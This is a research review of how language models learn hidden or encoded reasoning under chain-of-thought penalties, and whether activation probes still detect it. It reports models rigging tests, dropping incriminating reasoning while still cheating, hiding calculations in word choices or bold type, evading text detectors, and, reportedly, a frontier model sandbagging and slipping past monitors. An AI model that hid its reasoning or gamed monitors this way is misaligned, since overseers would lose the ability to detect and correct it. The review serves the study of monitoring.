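Fine-tuning can teach a code that isn't a translation of other text. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) fine-tuned models to take a four-letter secret from the prompt and encode it in fluent text by choosing between plausible words. This is steganographic messaging, in the terms used earlier. The logit lens is of little obvious use here, because the output is already English and the message is in the pattern of word choices.

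The researchers tested whether probes could find the secret in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral's Ministral-8B. They gave each model 1,000 prompts with different secrets and recorded its activations at four layers while it wrote 32 tokens. The instructions, such as a request for a short story, differed from those in the fine-tuning data. The researchers trained the probes on 800 of the samples and tested them on the other 200.

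The first kind of probe requires the investigator to know the scheme. It predicts each of the 32 bits that encode the secret, one bit per token. At the final layer, these probes were right 95–100% of the time on most fine-tuned models but only about 60% of the time on the original models, compared with 50% for guessing. At intermediate layers, their accuracy was generally similar on the fine-tuned and original models.

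This result is not very surprising, because the final-layer vector determines which token the model writes, and the token carries the bit. If a model follows the scheme reliably, its final layer has to contain the bits in some form. An investigator who knew the scheme could also decode the bits from the text alone.

The second kind of probe is more relevant to unknown codes because the investigator doesn't need to know how the text carries the secret. It uses activations from all 32 tokens to predict the secret itself, represented by the vectors that the model assigns to its four letters. Westphal and colleagues score the prediction by its cosine similarity to the true vector, with 0 for a random guess and 1 for perfect recovery. In one of the Llama models, similarity rose from 0.18 before fine-tuning to 0.51 after. That final score is clear evidence that the activations contain information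 about the secret, but it is well short of reading out the four letters.

The comparison with the original model is essential because the prompt contains the secret in plain text. Any model that attends to the prompt may have some trace of the secret in its activations, and the original models scored above zero. An auditor who had only the fine-tuned model would not know which score to treat as suspicious. It would also help to compare against a model fine-tuned on similar prompts for an innocent purpose, since ordinary training might also make a model attend more to the secret.

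In the first of two further checks, Westphal and colleagues tested whether the signal came from training a model only on covert messages. They mixed ordinary instruction-following examples into the fine-tuning data, at 25% of the total. The bit probes still reached at least 96% in 15 of 16 configurations, and the probe for the secret beat the original model in all 16.

The second check used scrambled bits, so that the text no longer revealed the secret. The probe for the secret still scored above the original model in most cases, so its success doesn't depend on a message that someone could decode from the text. The bit probes detected a difference in only three of eight cases. Some of the models may not have learned to send the scrambled bits.

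The exceptions also bear on the suspicion that low-rank training makes codes easier to read. In one version of the scrambled test, the similarity scores were as follows:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

For Llama, training all the weights left a stronger trace than LoRA did, but for Ministral it left none that the probe could detect. Low-rank training like LoRA therefore isn't necessary for a readable trace, though it may sometimes help.

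Ministral's low score may also be due to the prompts in the probe tests, which were general instructions. When Westphal and colleagues trained all of Ministral's weights on encyclopedia passages, the versions without scrambling passed on the complete secret for 73–75% of new prompts in the same style but for only 2–29% of general instructions. If the scrambled models were equally sensitive to prompt style, the probe may have found little because the models were sending little of the secret.

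None of these models was trained to evade a probe. Westphal and colleagues warn that training designed for that purpose might let a model avoid detection by linear probes, and a follow-up in June 2026 tested this.

### From taught codes to invented ones

Results from the fine-tuned models show that a code's meaning can remain in the activations even when the text is unreadable. The prompts contained no instructions that could explain this result. Whether the same is true of codes that models invent depends on what training encourages the model to change.

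Reinforcement learning also starts from a model that already works in English, so a penalty on certain words might change only the last step before the model writes. If so, the logit lens could recover "Heads" from a middle layer of the coin model, as it recovered "Albany".

But the reward doesn't require the model to keep that intermediate step. The ROT-13 model has to reproduce a translation of a particular English text, so it benefits from computing the English first, but the coin model only has to get the answer right and avoid two words. Further training could connect the state of the coin directly to "R", without computing any vector that the output matrix would turn into "Heads". The lens would then fail, though a probe for the state of the coin might still succeed.

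Nobody would need to break the code to train such a probe. Westphal and colleagues labelled the data for their second probe with the secrets they had placed in the prompts, which they could have done without knowing how the model carried those secrets. An experimenter who knows the sequence of coin flips could label the coin model's activations in the same way. Refitted probes are therefore possible for some invented codes, provided the experimenter can vary or calculate the hidden content, but there would be no such label for a plan that the model formed by itself.

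Taught codes are also a selected sample, because researchers choose codes that they can describe and that a model can learn from examples. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* originally included two harder ciphers but dropped them because the fine-tuned model could not produce the required answers in them. In most of the remaining ciphers, every message has an exact English equivalent, which lets researchers grade a reconstruction. A code that a model invents might instead use one symbol for several ideas, or its symbols might change meaning with the context. Success on ROT-13 does not show how often training would produce such a code.

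## What codes have models learned under training pressure?

Fang and Marks supplied both a cipher and an English original for every training example. Reinforcement learning supplies neither, only a reward. When developers also penalise parts of the reasoning text, the reward has the general form

r = r_task − p_CoT,

where r_task rewards a correct result and p_CoT grows when an output monitor objects to the chain of thought. Nothing in this formula asks for a code. A model can score well by giving up whatever the monitor objects to, which is presumably what the developer wants. It can also put the same reasoning in other words, stop mentioning what it is doing, or reason inside text that seems to be about something else. A probe would have something different to read in each case.

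### What the reward pays for

In the coin experiment, Skaf and colleagues used a reward with three terms:

r = r_task − p_CoT − p_length, where p_CoT = 1 − e^(−0.075n).

The task term is 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. The count n is the number of banned strings in the chain of thought, with slightly less weight on strings added to the list later in training. The length term subtracts 2 points if the response is 30 tokens or shorter.

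The length term is there to stop silent guessing from beating open reasoning. Without it, a model that wrote no reasoning and guessed would earn 0.55 on average, because half of its guesses would be right. A model that solves the task in plain words, with n = 10, earns 1 − 0.53 = 0.47. Solving the task in code would beat both with a score of 1. Because of the exponential, removing a banned string raises the score more when fewer remain. Removing the last one gains 0.07, while going from 40 to 39 gains 0.004.

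The penalty also had to be introduced in stages. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* (2025), a post about the same coin runs, explains that the model was wordy at first and often used the letters "h" and "t". Penalising those letters too early could shrink the chain of thought to almost nothing and ruin the model's accuracy.

Skaf and colleagues met a similar problem in a second task, where a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what characters in a story know and believe. The reward penalised certain character names in the chain of thought. When the researchers added the task score and the name score, the model wrote random tokens that weren't names and didn't attempt the questions. They switched to a weighted harmonic mean of the two scores, which is close to zero whenever either score is.

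So the researchers closed off easier ways of avoiding the penalty before the models learned codes. Their results are good evidence that a model can learn a code under a penalty, but much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary developer's penalty would lead to one.

### Substituted words

Even with this help, only one of three final coin runs converged in six hours of training. The post describes runs that stalled while the model wrote "Flip 1: H, Flip 2: T", although changing a single "H" to almost any other letter would have raised the reward. When the prompt suggested writing "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, the model learned quickly and consistently. Adding ready-made coded solutions to the training batches also sped up learning. The difficulty seems to have been finding a code by chance, since the model had little trouble using one. This may matter less in larger training runs,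 which try many more responses, but the experiments used only small models and little computing power.

The coin code is also more complicated than "R" for heads and "L" for tails. The post prints a chain of thought from the model that the researchers used to test whether the letters mattered. It reads S, L, R, L, S, R, and the answer is heads. "L" and "R" appear to mean tails and heads, but "S" seems to mean that the coin is on the same side as before, so a reader has to go back to the last "L" or "R" to translate it. If the model is tracking the coin at "S", its activations there should represent the current side, and a probe trained on the known flips could look for it.

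Several other runs settled on "S" and "D". The post lists these as replacements for heads and tails, but a reader commented that they may stand for "same" and "different", the terms the prompt uses to describe each flip. If so, the letters copy the input, and the model would work out the final side at the end. A probe for the coin's side might then find nothing at the letters, even though nothing is hidden in the text. The published test covers the model that used "R" and "L", so it doesn't show what "S" and "D" meant.

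When a banned word had an obvious synonym, the model used it. Skaf and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter coin model to multiply and penalised the asterisk, so it wrote "times". When they banned "times" and several related strings, it wrote "\cdot", the typesetting command for a multiplication dot. When they banned about 70 alternatives, it used a different Unicode character that looks like an asterisk. The post reports that in a logic puzzle about invented creatures, a model banned from writing "tumpus" wrote "tumpsus".

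These substitutes already meant multiplication, or looked like the original word, before training began. A multiplication probe trained on the plain asterisk would have a good chance of working on "\cdot", because the model learned from ordinary text that both mean the same thing. The letters in the coin code had no such connection to heads and tails, so they are a harder case. A better filter might be enough for either kind of code, though.

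The story task tested whether a substitution spreads beyond the strings the reward penalised. Skaf and colleagues kept some character names out of training. The model still used those names less as training went on, replacing them with initials, nicknames, general nouns, Chinese characters or the invented name "Raz". Penalising one harmless habit might therefore teach a model a more general one. In early runs, the model picked up a code from an unrelated instruction in the prompt to answer in lower case. It began to write names in lower case, which got them past the string check.

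The evidence for a general code is weaker here than in the coin task, because the researchers sorted the replacements by hand and ran the forced-letter test only on the coin model. Some of the published samples also read more like confusion than encoding. For example, one contains a long passage about whether "Mixology" is a person or a brand. But task scores stayed roughly level overall, so the confusion can't have been universal.

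In one early sample, the model writes "j" for Julia and, in the next sentence, "j" for Joshua. The letter doesn't identify the character, so the model has to work it out from the context. This would make the sample an interesting test for a probe. If the model's activations represent the two people separately, a probe could recover which one each "j" refers to, even though the text leaves this ambiguous.

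### Reasoning that disappears from the text

A model can also avoid the penalty by leaving the offending thought out. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training when a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its chain of thought. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring, such as by rigging the tests that check a program. According to Skaf and colleagues' summary, the model stopped writing the incriminating reasoning but kept hacking.

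That result doesn't show that the model had moved its reasoning into a code. Schulz and colleagues point out that nobody had shown the suppressed text to be part of the computation. The 2025 post also notes that the hacks don't seem complex enough to require written reasoning. If a model can hack without reasoning in writing, it can keep hacking after a penalty removes its written commentary.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems, with a flaw planted in the task reward so that any negative number earned as much as the correct answer. The reward also depended on the verdict of a monitor that read the chain of thought. The model learned to write reasoning that looked like genuine mathematics and then give an answer that exploited the flaw.

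To discourage this, the researchers added a reward for reasoning that predicts the answer. For an answer o, a question x and a chain of thought z, they estimate

Î = log π(o | z, x) − log [average of π(o | z′, x) over 16 chains of thought z′],

where π is the probability the model assigns, and the 16 chains are different attempts at the same question. If the model would answer −1 after any of its chains of thought, the two terms are nearly equal and the reward is about zero. If its own chain gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and the average is 0.1, the reward is log 9, or about 2.2. The extra reward reduced both the hacking and the fooling of the monitor.

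The formula doesn't distinguish a readable chain of thought from a coded one. The coin model's "R" and "L" would score well because they predict the answer. The text stayed legible in the team's three environments, but this kind of reward protects against missing reasoning much more directly than against a code.

Penalties on the final output can have a similar effect. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems without a chain of thought. The model could cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests. When a larger language model judged the responses and penalised apparent cheating, the trained model still ended up cheating in most of the ten runs.

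The cheating responses looked different, however. In runs with a judge, 29% of hacks included an explanation after the code and 21% included printed test cases with labels, compared with 5% for each in runs without a judge. Both features correlated very weakly with lower judge accuracy (about −0.03), so neither alone explains much of the evasion. The added prose seems to make the hack look innocent, and there is no sign that it carries a message.

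Wong and colleagues also flipped some of the true labels to simulate monitors that make random mistakes. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these simulated monitors did as well as the real ones or better, including real monitors that were more accurate before training. Random mistakes give the model no pattern to learn, whereas a real monitor makes the same mistake each time the model uses the same trick, so the model learns the trick during training.

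Omission poses a different problem for a probe than a code does, because the text contains nothing to decode. The probe would have to detect the hack itself or the intention to carry it out. Labels are easy to get in these experiments, since anyone can check whether an answer is negative or a program has replaced its tests. It is less clear when the probe should fire. A model that can write a negative number without planning may have no trace of the hack in its activations until it reaches the answer, so a probe that reads only the chain of thought could miss it.

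### Computation inside unrelated text

Schulz and colleagues set out to train the hardest case, in which a model with its chain of thought turned off hides a calculation in its answer to something else. In the main reinforcement-learning runs, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model had to answer a math word problem while tracking a running total of zeros and ones, where 1 + 1 returns to 0. It had to record each value by putting a word in bold or leaving it plain. The prompt explained this scheme and gave an example.

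The reward was

R = 0.1·f + a·d, with d = 1 − 0.1(s − 1).

Here f is 1 if the response has the right format, a is the share of running values that a program can decode from the text, and s is a score from 1 to 10 for how suspicious the answer looks to GPT-5-mini, which isn't given the encoding scheme. The reward for accurate encoding is multiplied by a suspicion term, so an innocent-looking answer with no encoded values gets credit only for values that match by luck. The model therefore doesn't benefit from leaving the values out, whereas omission could raise its reward in the coin task.

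The runs differed in what the model had to hide and the text it had to hide it in. Guessing would score 50% in every run.

| Behaviour | Cover text and scheme | What the reward scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded reasoning | No cover, code words given | Every value | Near-perfect almost at once |
| Steganographic messaging | Maths answer, bold type | Every value | Near-perfect in about 100 steps |
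| Steganographic reasoning | Maths answer, bold type | Every value | 69% at step 760 |
| Steganographic reasoning | Maths answer, scheme designed by the model | Every value | 54–59% from step 100 to step 280 |
| Steganographic reasoning | Knapsack puzzle, item A packed or not | Every value | 100% in about 20 steps |
| Steganographic reasoning, 35B model | Knapsack puzzle, item A packed or not | Final answer only | Chance after 40 steps |
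| Steganographic reasoning, 397B model | Knapsack puzzle, item A packed or not | Final answer only | 100% by step 30 |

The model encoded the first of five values correctly and was near chance from the third onwards. Its 69% accuracy is about what it would get by encoding two values correctly and guessing the other three, which would give 70%. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the model works out the first few values internally and then writes them down, which amounts to messaging.

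They propose that steganographic reasoning is difficult because the model must do so much for each token. It has to calculate, encode and write sensible prose all at once, whereas messaging and encoded reasoning each require only part of that work. The experiments didn't test this explanation, but it fits the knapsack result. Whether any one trial packing includes item A is arbitrary, so the model doesn't have to work on the puzzle while it encodes a value.

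The run with the 397-billion-parameter model is the most worrying because the reward depended only on the last value, not the hidden steps, yet the model's encoding of all nine values rose to 100%. However, the prompt had described the scheme, so the model adopted a code it had been given. Its answers were also fairly conspicuous. Their mean suspicion score was 5.2 and still falling when training stopped at step 40, while the paper's threshold for a covert response is 3 or below.

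Fine-tuning on correct examples removes the need to discover a code, but steganographic reasoning was still hard to learn. Across six models of up to 975 billion parameters, encoded reasoning passed 95% accuracy within 200 steps every time. When models did learn steganographic reasoning on a general cover text, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as for messaging, and in several cases they never learned it.

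The 35-billion-parameter model took the longest to succeed, and it also improved suddenly. It got no complete nine-value sequence right until step 4,300, and fewer than 10% right until about step 9,500. Within roughly 900 more steps it passed 90%. Anyone who tested the model only occasionally and counted whole sequences would have had little warning.

Prompting alone rarely produced the behaviour. Only GPT-5.5, of nine models, succeeded on the knapsack puzzle, with 92% accuracy on a 24-step calculation compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. Schulz and colleagues also re-examined a report by Zolkowski and colleagues (2025) that GPT-4.5 did slightly better on a tracking task when told to hide its reasoning in first letters or word counts. The hiding instructions had explained the task more fully than the baseline prompt did. When both prompts included the explanation, two of seven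 comparable models still did better with the hiding instructions. However, the hidden states weren't in their text, since decoding the first letters recovered 10–40% of states, below the 50% expected by chance.

### Does the model read what it wrote?

A model with high encoding accuracy could still calculate everything internally and add a matching trace to its answer. The error-injection test is meant to distinguish such a model from one that uses the encoded values in its calculation. The researchers take text the model has written, change one encoded value, cut off everything after it and let the model continue.

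If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct running values are 1, 1, 0, 1. If someone changes the second value to 0, a model that reads its own trace will continue with 1, 0, while a model that recalculates from the inputs will continue with the correct 0, 1.

In the two successful knapsack runs, 84% and 71% of later values followed the error, wherever it occurred. In the fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model, which kept a total that wraps around at 3, the share was 2.5%, 8%, 19% and 45% for errors in the first four values, respectively, and 80–95% for later errors. The model seems to recalculate short sequences internally and rely on the text for longer ones.

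Other models were less consistent. On the same calculation, 28% of Nemotron-3-Super's later values followed the error and 43% returned to the correct sequence, compared with 53% and 24% for Inkling-Small. The remaining values matched neither. Models with identical training can therefore differ in how much their later calculations depend on the code they write.

The choice of calculation also matters. A transformer can add up a list of zeros and ones in parallel, without writing the running totals. Schulz and colleagues used a harder test, a shell game in which the model tracks a ball under one of five cups through a series of rotations and swaps. Complexity theory suggests that a fixed transformer can follow this internally for only a limited number of moves, though we can't tell from the theory whether ten is too many. Of the three models that learned this task, two mostly followed injected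 errors and the third was evenly split.

The researchers call their evidence good but not conclusive. An injected error puts the model in a situation it never encountered in training, so the test shows only whether the model follows the text or its internal calculation when the two disagree. The forced letters in the coin experiment have the same limitation. If a forced "R" is wrong for half the prompts and the model carries it forward faithfully, accuracy should fall to about 50%, close to what Skaf and colleagues found.

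The error-injection results also suggest where a probe might find the running value. For the first three or four steps, the value may be in the activations before the model writes anything. After that, it should appear only once the model has read the previous encoded value, and it has to be available when the model decides whether to pack item A. Researchers know the inputs, so they could label every step and test these predictions. As with the bits in Westphal and colleagues' models, a probe would almost automatically succeed at the last layer, so success at an earlier layer would be better evidence of how the model reasons.

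### Two uses of one word

Skaf and colleagues define steganographic reasoning relative to a monitor. If the monitor checks for a list of strings, "\cdot" counts as steganographic only until someone adds it to the list. Schulz and colleagues also require the text to look innocent, and they object that the text of Skaf's models stays legible.

Their objection matters for forecasting. If "R" and "L" count as steganographic reasoning, then a penalty from a simple string check has already produced it in a small model. By the stricter definition, reinforcement learning has produced it only with the knapsack cover, in models whose prompts contained the scheme. The stricter definition also depends on the monitor, because GPT-5-mini judges what looks innocent, and the paper concedes that a monitor with a description of the formatting schemes could decode them directly.

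For probes, the looser results may be a more useful guide to what training produces first. When a single word or character was enough to satisfy a monitor, models found one. But the harder case can't be ruled out for agents, which make many arbitrary choices, such as variable names. Schulz and colleagues identify these choices as places where a model could hide a calculation.

### Deployed models

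Schulz and colleagues say that nobody has observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. They give three possible reasons: developers put little direct pressure on the chain of thought, models have too little control over it, or the skill is hard to learn. Their experiments address only the third.

Models' control over their chain of thought has probably increased. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests from March 2026 in which models had to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The coin model learned to do something similar. Most of the models tested succeeded less than 10% of the time, and longer reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered the rate. Forkast, a news site, reports that OpenAI's score for this kind of control rose from 16.1%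 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The two sets of figures may not be comparable, but weak control is a less convincing explanation for Astra than it was for earlier models.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports no evidence of steganographic reasoning, but says Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When instructed to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Besides these adversarial evaluations, the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, records a decrease on the standard ones. So far, this looks more like omission than a code. But steganographic reasoning would by definition look ordinary, so how reassuring the lack of evidence is depends on the quality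 of the search.

Astra's design might contribute. It reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly. This lets it do more computation before it writes a token, and Forkast links this to less legible reasoning. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reason without any text people can follow.

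OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. But it disclosed, in an announcement reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought during some training of released models. It said it had corrected the problem and found no clear evidence of damage to monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The graders were language models that read transcripts and gave scores that fed into the reward, so any score lowered because of the reasoning would have acted as an unintended p_CoT. Other developers have put pressure on the chain of thought on purpose. Skaf and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which rewarded coherent reasoning text.

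Keeping graders away from the chain of thought may not be enough to keep it readable. Anwar, Bakker and their co-authors found that reasoning can become obscure with no pressure on it, and Wong and colleagues cite work suggesting that penalties on outputs alone can have the same effect. OpenAI now checks for this during training as well as before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company. Apollo will assess, among other claims, that training did not incentivise subversion and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

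OpenAI now monitors all of its frontier reinforcement-learning runs using activation probes as well as text, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026). The probes are the first layer, followed by models that review reasoning and tool use. Because the monitored model's weights change during a run, probes that OpenAI doesn't retrain along the way are frozen probes, and they have to keep working as the model learns new habits.

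## Do probes still work after training against a monitor that reads the text?

An output monitor scores only text, so two versions of a model that write the same text get the same reward, however much their activations differ. Training against such a monitor therefore gives the model no direct incentive to defeat a probe that plays no part in the reward, and no incentive to keep the probe working.

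### What a penalty on text can reach

For a prompt x, reinforcement learning tries to increase the expected reward

J = Σ π(y | x) · r(y),

where the sum runs over every possible text y, π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y, and r(y) is the reward, including any penalty from the monitor. The activations do not appear in this formula. They matter only because they determine π.

For example, suppose someone swaps the first two entries of the residual stream at every layer and rearranges the weights that read and write them to match. The model still gives every text the same probability, so J stays the same. But a probe that relied on the first entry now receives what the second entry used to hold, and it may do no better than chance. Refitting the probe would fully restore its performance.

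Training is very unlikely to make this swap, because it changes the weights in small steps meant to improve the text. But each weight takes part in many computations, so an update that makes one word less likely also shifts activations that have little to do with that word. The reward corrects such a shift only if the shift makes the text worse.

A penalty on text can also weaken a probe more directly. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task by hard-coding the expected answer, and says so in a comment. A probe trained on such examples might respond to the hard-coding or to the model's plan to write the comment. Before the model is trained against a monitor, these two kinds of probe could have identical scores, because the comment and the hard-coding occur together. If the monitor penalises the comment, training will suppress the plan, and a probe that relied on the plan will stop detecting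 the cheating even though it continues. A probe for the hard-coding should keep working, because the program still needs the stored answer to pass.

### Reuse and drift

The main reason to expect a probe to keep working is that a pretrained model already has some way of representing heads, tails or a hard-coded answer, and it can reuse that representation. Learning a new one would take more training and bring no extra reward.

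A Stanford course project gives some evidence that probes can still work after reinforcement learning, though no monitor judged the reasoning. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters to combine three or four numbers into an equation that reaches a target, and a program checked the equation. At the end of the reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether the next answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.904 before reinforcement learning and 0.980 after 100 steps of it. Probes fitted to one version of the model also scored at least 0.95 on the other. That is higher than the 0.904 from a probe fitted to the earlier version, so the test conditions presumably differed, but the probes clearly still worked without being refitted.

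The probe did not improve everywhere, and its AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.852 where the model wrote phrases such as "this works". So training changed where the information was easiest to read, even though the reward did not penalise the text. The task also favoured the probe, because training rewarded correct answers and the probe predicted correctness. Training with a reward that includes a text monitor might not improve a probe for misbehaviour in the same way.

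Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which might seem to protect probes. In its usual form, the penalty subtracts

β · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

from the reward, where π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength. This formula contains only the probabilities of texts, so the model with two swapped entries would pay nothing. The penalty can still help indirectly. If it keeps the model's writing close to the original, training has less to change, and there should be fewer side effects.

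Probes are also more likely to keep working if the model needs the text it writes to complete its task, because it then has to recover the meaning of its own code somewhere in its activations. But that meaning may not be in the form that an older probe was trained to detect.

The case for drift depends mostly on longer training. A hundred training steps may be enough to replace one word with another but not to change how the model processes the task. With more training, the model might compress several reasoning steps into one symbol and, like the coin model, no longer need the English in between. Side effects would also have more time to accumulate.

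### Tests in which the model fooled the monitor

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, comes closest to testing this directly. The researchers trained open models with a reward that combined task success with a monitor's verdict on the chain of thought. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept cheating, as models had in earlier work by Baker and colleagues.

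One of the paper's two environments consists of simple programming problems that a model could solve honestly. In the other, Largest Island, only cheating earns the reward. After the models had learned to fool the monitor, linear probes on the residual stream at reasoning tokens still had high recall.

The abstract gives no figure for recall, though, and no false-positive rate. High recall is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, since a probe that always fires has a recall of 100%. False positives may be especially hard to measure on Largest Island, because a model trained where only cheating is rewarded may produce few honest responses to test the probe on. The abstract also leaves out which models were used and whether the probes were frozen or refitted, so it is unclear whether an existing monitor would have kept working.

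For learned codes, the larger gap is that the experiment doesn't establish that the innocent-looking reasoning carried a hidden meaning. The models may have left the cheating out of the text, in which case there was no code to read. The probes detected that a model was cheating but did not recover any hidden content.

The paper also reports that cheating makes the activations at reasoning tokens diverge from those at answer tokens. One possible explanation is that the model's written reasoning no longer leads to its answer. A monitor could perhaps use this divergence as a warning sign without identifying what the model had concealed.

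Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case in *HACKTRACE*. They had the language model Qwen3-8B solve programming problems against a few visible tests that it could not edit. In the prompt, they told the model to pass "by any means necessary" and said that printing the expected outputs would count as success. With this permission, 22% of its attempts on test problems were shortcuts, compared with 0.9% without it.

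They then trained the model with the reward

R − 10ψ.

R is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and ψ is a text detector's estimate of the probability that the solution is a shortcut. The detector was a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs. A successful shortcut with ψ = 0.9 would receive a reward of −8, while the same shortcut with ψ = 0.05 would receive 0.5, so the model could raise its reward by 8.5 by changing its wording.

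The penalty worked at first. Between steps 21 and 120, only 5.6% of passing solutions were shortcuts, compared with well over half in training without a penalty. Over the next 120 steps, the shortcuts returned and the detector's AUROC on them fell from its initial 0.96 to 0.14, meaning it usually ranked shortcuts as less suspicious than honest solutions. By then the model had mostly stopped writing comments, whereas in the researchers' original data, 93% of the shortcuts that didn't alter the tests included a comment naming the trick.

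Jiang and colleagues had also fitted an activation probe before this training, which gives each token a linear score and then combines the scores. They kept the probe frozen and left it out of the reward. It still flagged 96% of the shortcuts, which suggests that it did not depend on the comments.

The AUROC estimates are imprecise because most of the remaining shortcuts came from a few of the eight training runs. The 95% interval is 0.85 to 1.00 for the probe and 0.08 to 0.78 for the text detector. It is also unclear how common the shortcuts had become. The paper reports that they made up 46% of passing solutions, but they make up 22% of the solutions it analyses (344 shortcuts and 1,233 honest solutions). Averaging over runs of unequal size might explain the difference.

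The researchers also checked whether training changed how the model represents cheating. They ran 319 solutions through the original model and 71 trained versions, most of them trained with a probe in the reward, and used a method related to the logit lens to map the activations to words. When they averaged over the tokens of each program, the contrast between cheating and honest solutions was nearly the same in the trained models as in the original, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.95. At a single token after a question about honesty, the similarity was only 0.61. Averaging over hundreds of tokens probably explains some of this difference, but a probe that reads one fixed position may also be more fragile than one that reads the whole program.

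### Would reading the text have been enough?

A probe can score almost perfectly and still be unnecessary, because a detector that reads only the text might do as well. For example, a model might learn to copy a wrong answer from the prompt because a faulty checker accepts it. A probe might separate copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC close to 1, but so could a line of code that compares the answer with the prompt. To find out what access to the activations adds, researchers have to test a text-only detector on the same cases.

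Jiang and colleagues did this for the shortcuts that got past their word-frequency detector. One of the alternative detectors uses seven features of the program, such as how many of the visible test outputs appear in it as constants. The other adds 15 features that describe edits to the tests, though the model could not edit the tests here. Neither detector was used in this training.

| Detector | In the reward? | Shortcuts flagged | AUROC |
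|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | Yes | 1% | 0.14 |
| 7 program features | No | 89% | 0.96 |
| 22 program and test features | No | 78% | 0.91 |
| Activation probe | No | 96% | 0.85–1.00 (interval) |

The probe flagged the most shortcuts. Both alternative text detectors also caught most of them, but they flagged 17% and 9% of honest solutions. The probe may therefore have kept working more because it was left out of the reward than because it reads activations. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* raises the same question, and testing a second text monitor that was not used in training would help to answer it.

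Using a text detector in the reward did not always ruin it, either. When Jiang and colleagues used the 22-feature detector as the penalty in separate runs, the model did not learn to evade it within 240 steps, and the shortcut rate on new problems stayed around 1.2%. A model can drop a comment without changing what its program does, but a program that prints a stored answer generally has to contain that answer in some form. The detector relied on something the shortcut needed, much as a load-bearing code needs its symbols.

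Simple word counts are also a weak baseline for text-only detection. When the researchers asked an untrained Qwen3-8B whether each finished solution took a shortcut, its answers scored 0.995 on problems with uneditable tests, compared with 0.997 for their best activation-only probe. Both scores come from comparing solutions to the same problem, so neither detector could succeed by recognising which problems invite cheating. On problems where the model could edit the tests, Qwen3-8B's answers scored only 0.672 and the probe scored 0.981, but the 22 text features scored 0.991.

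A stronger comparison uses the original model. Jiang and colleagues fed it solutions written by trained versions of the model and looked for words such as "hardcoded" and "expected" in its intermediate activations. A classifier built on these readings scored 0.990, and still scored 0.969 on solutions whose code contained none of a list of telltale words. Although this method uses activations, it counts as a text-only monitor here because anyone with the original weights could run it on a finished program without access to the activations of the model that wrote the program.

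This comparison would be especially informative for a learned code. Researchers could give the same prompts and coded text to the trained model and the original model, then fit a probe to each. If only the trained model's probe could read the hidden meaning, it would have to be using something that training had added, such as knowledge of the code. If both probes worked equally well, the text would already contain enough information for a probe to recover the meaning from a model that had never learned the code.

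The coin model's "R" and "L" would be easy for a text-only reader, so a probe would add little. The story sample in which "j" stands for both Julia and Joshua would be a better test, if researchers also gave it to a good text-only reader.

### When a decision becomes readable

A probe that only matches a text reader may still be useful if its warning comes earlier. In *HACKTRACE*, the activation probe scored 0.917 halfway through the model's final response, 0.949 three-quarters of the way through, and 0.987 at the end. These scores don't show that the warning came before the shortcut, because a model may write the incriminating line early. The probe added about 3 milliseconds of computation per response.

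How early a warning can come depends on when the model decides. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied this with an assistant that follows a group conversation and chooses whether to speak. They fitted linear probes to Qwen3-8B at several points in its chain of thought and compared them with a classifier that used only word counts from the prompt.

| Where the probe reads | AUROC for the decision |
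|---|---|
| Text-only classifier on the prompt | 0.631 |
| Before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.976 |

The early probes barely beat the word counts, so the score of 0.664 is weak evidence that the model had started to decide before it wrote anything. The decision seems to become readable only towards the end, although the test covered just 196 examples.

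This changed when Mendi and Bent trained another version of the model to give its decision immediately, with no reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt then scored 0.997, while word counts scored 0.621. So training can change where a probe can read the decision, from the end of the reasoning to the start, depending on whether the model still needs the reasoning to decide.

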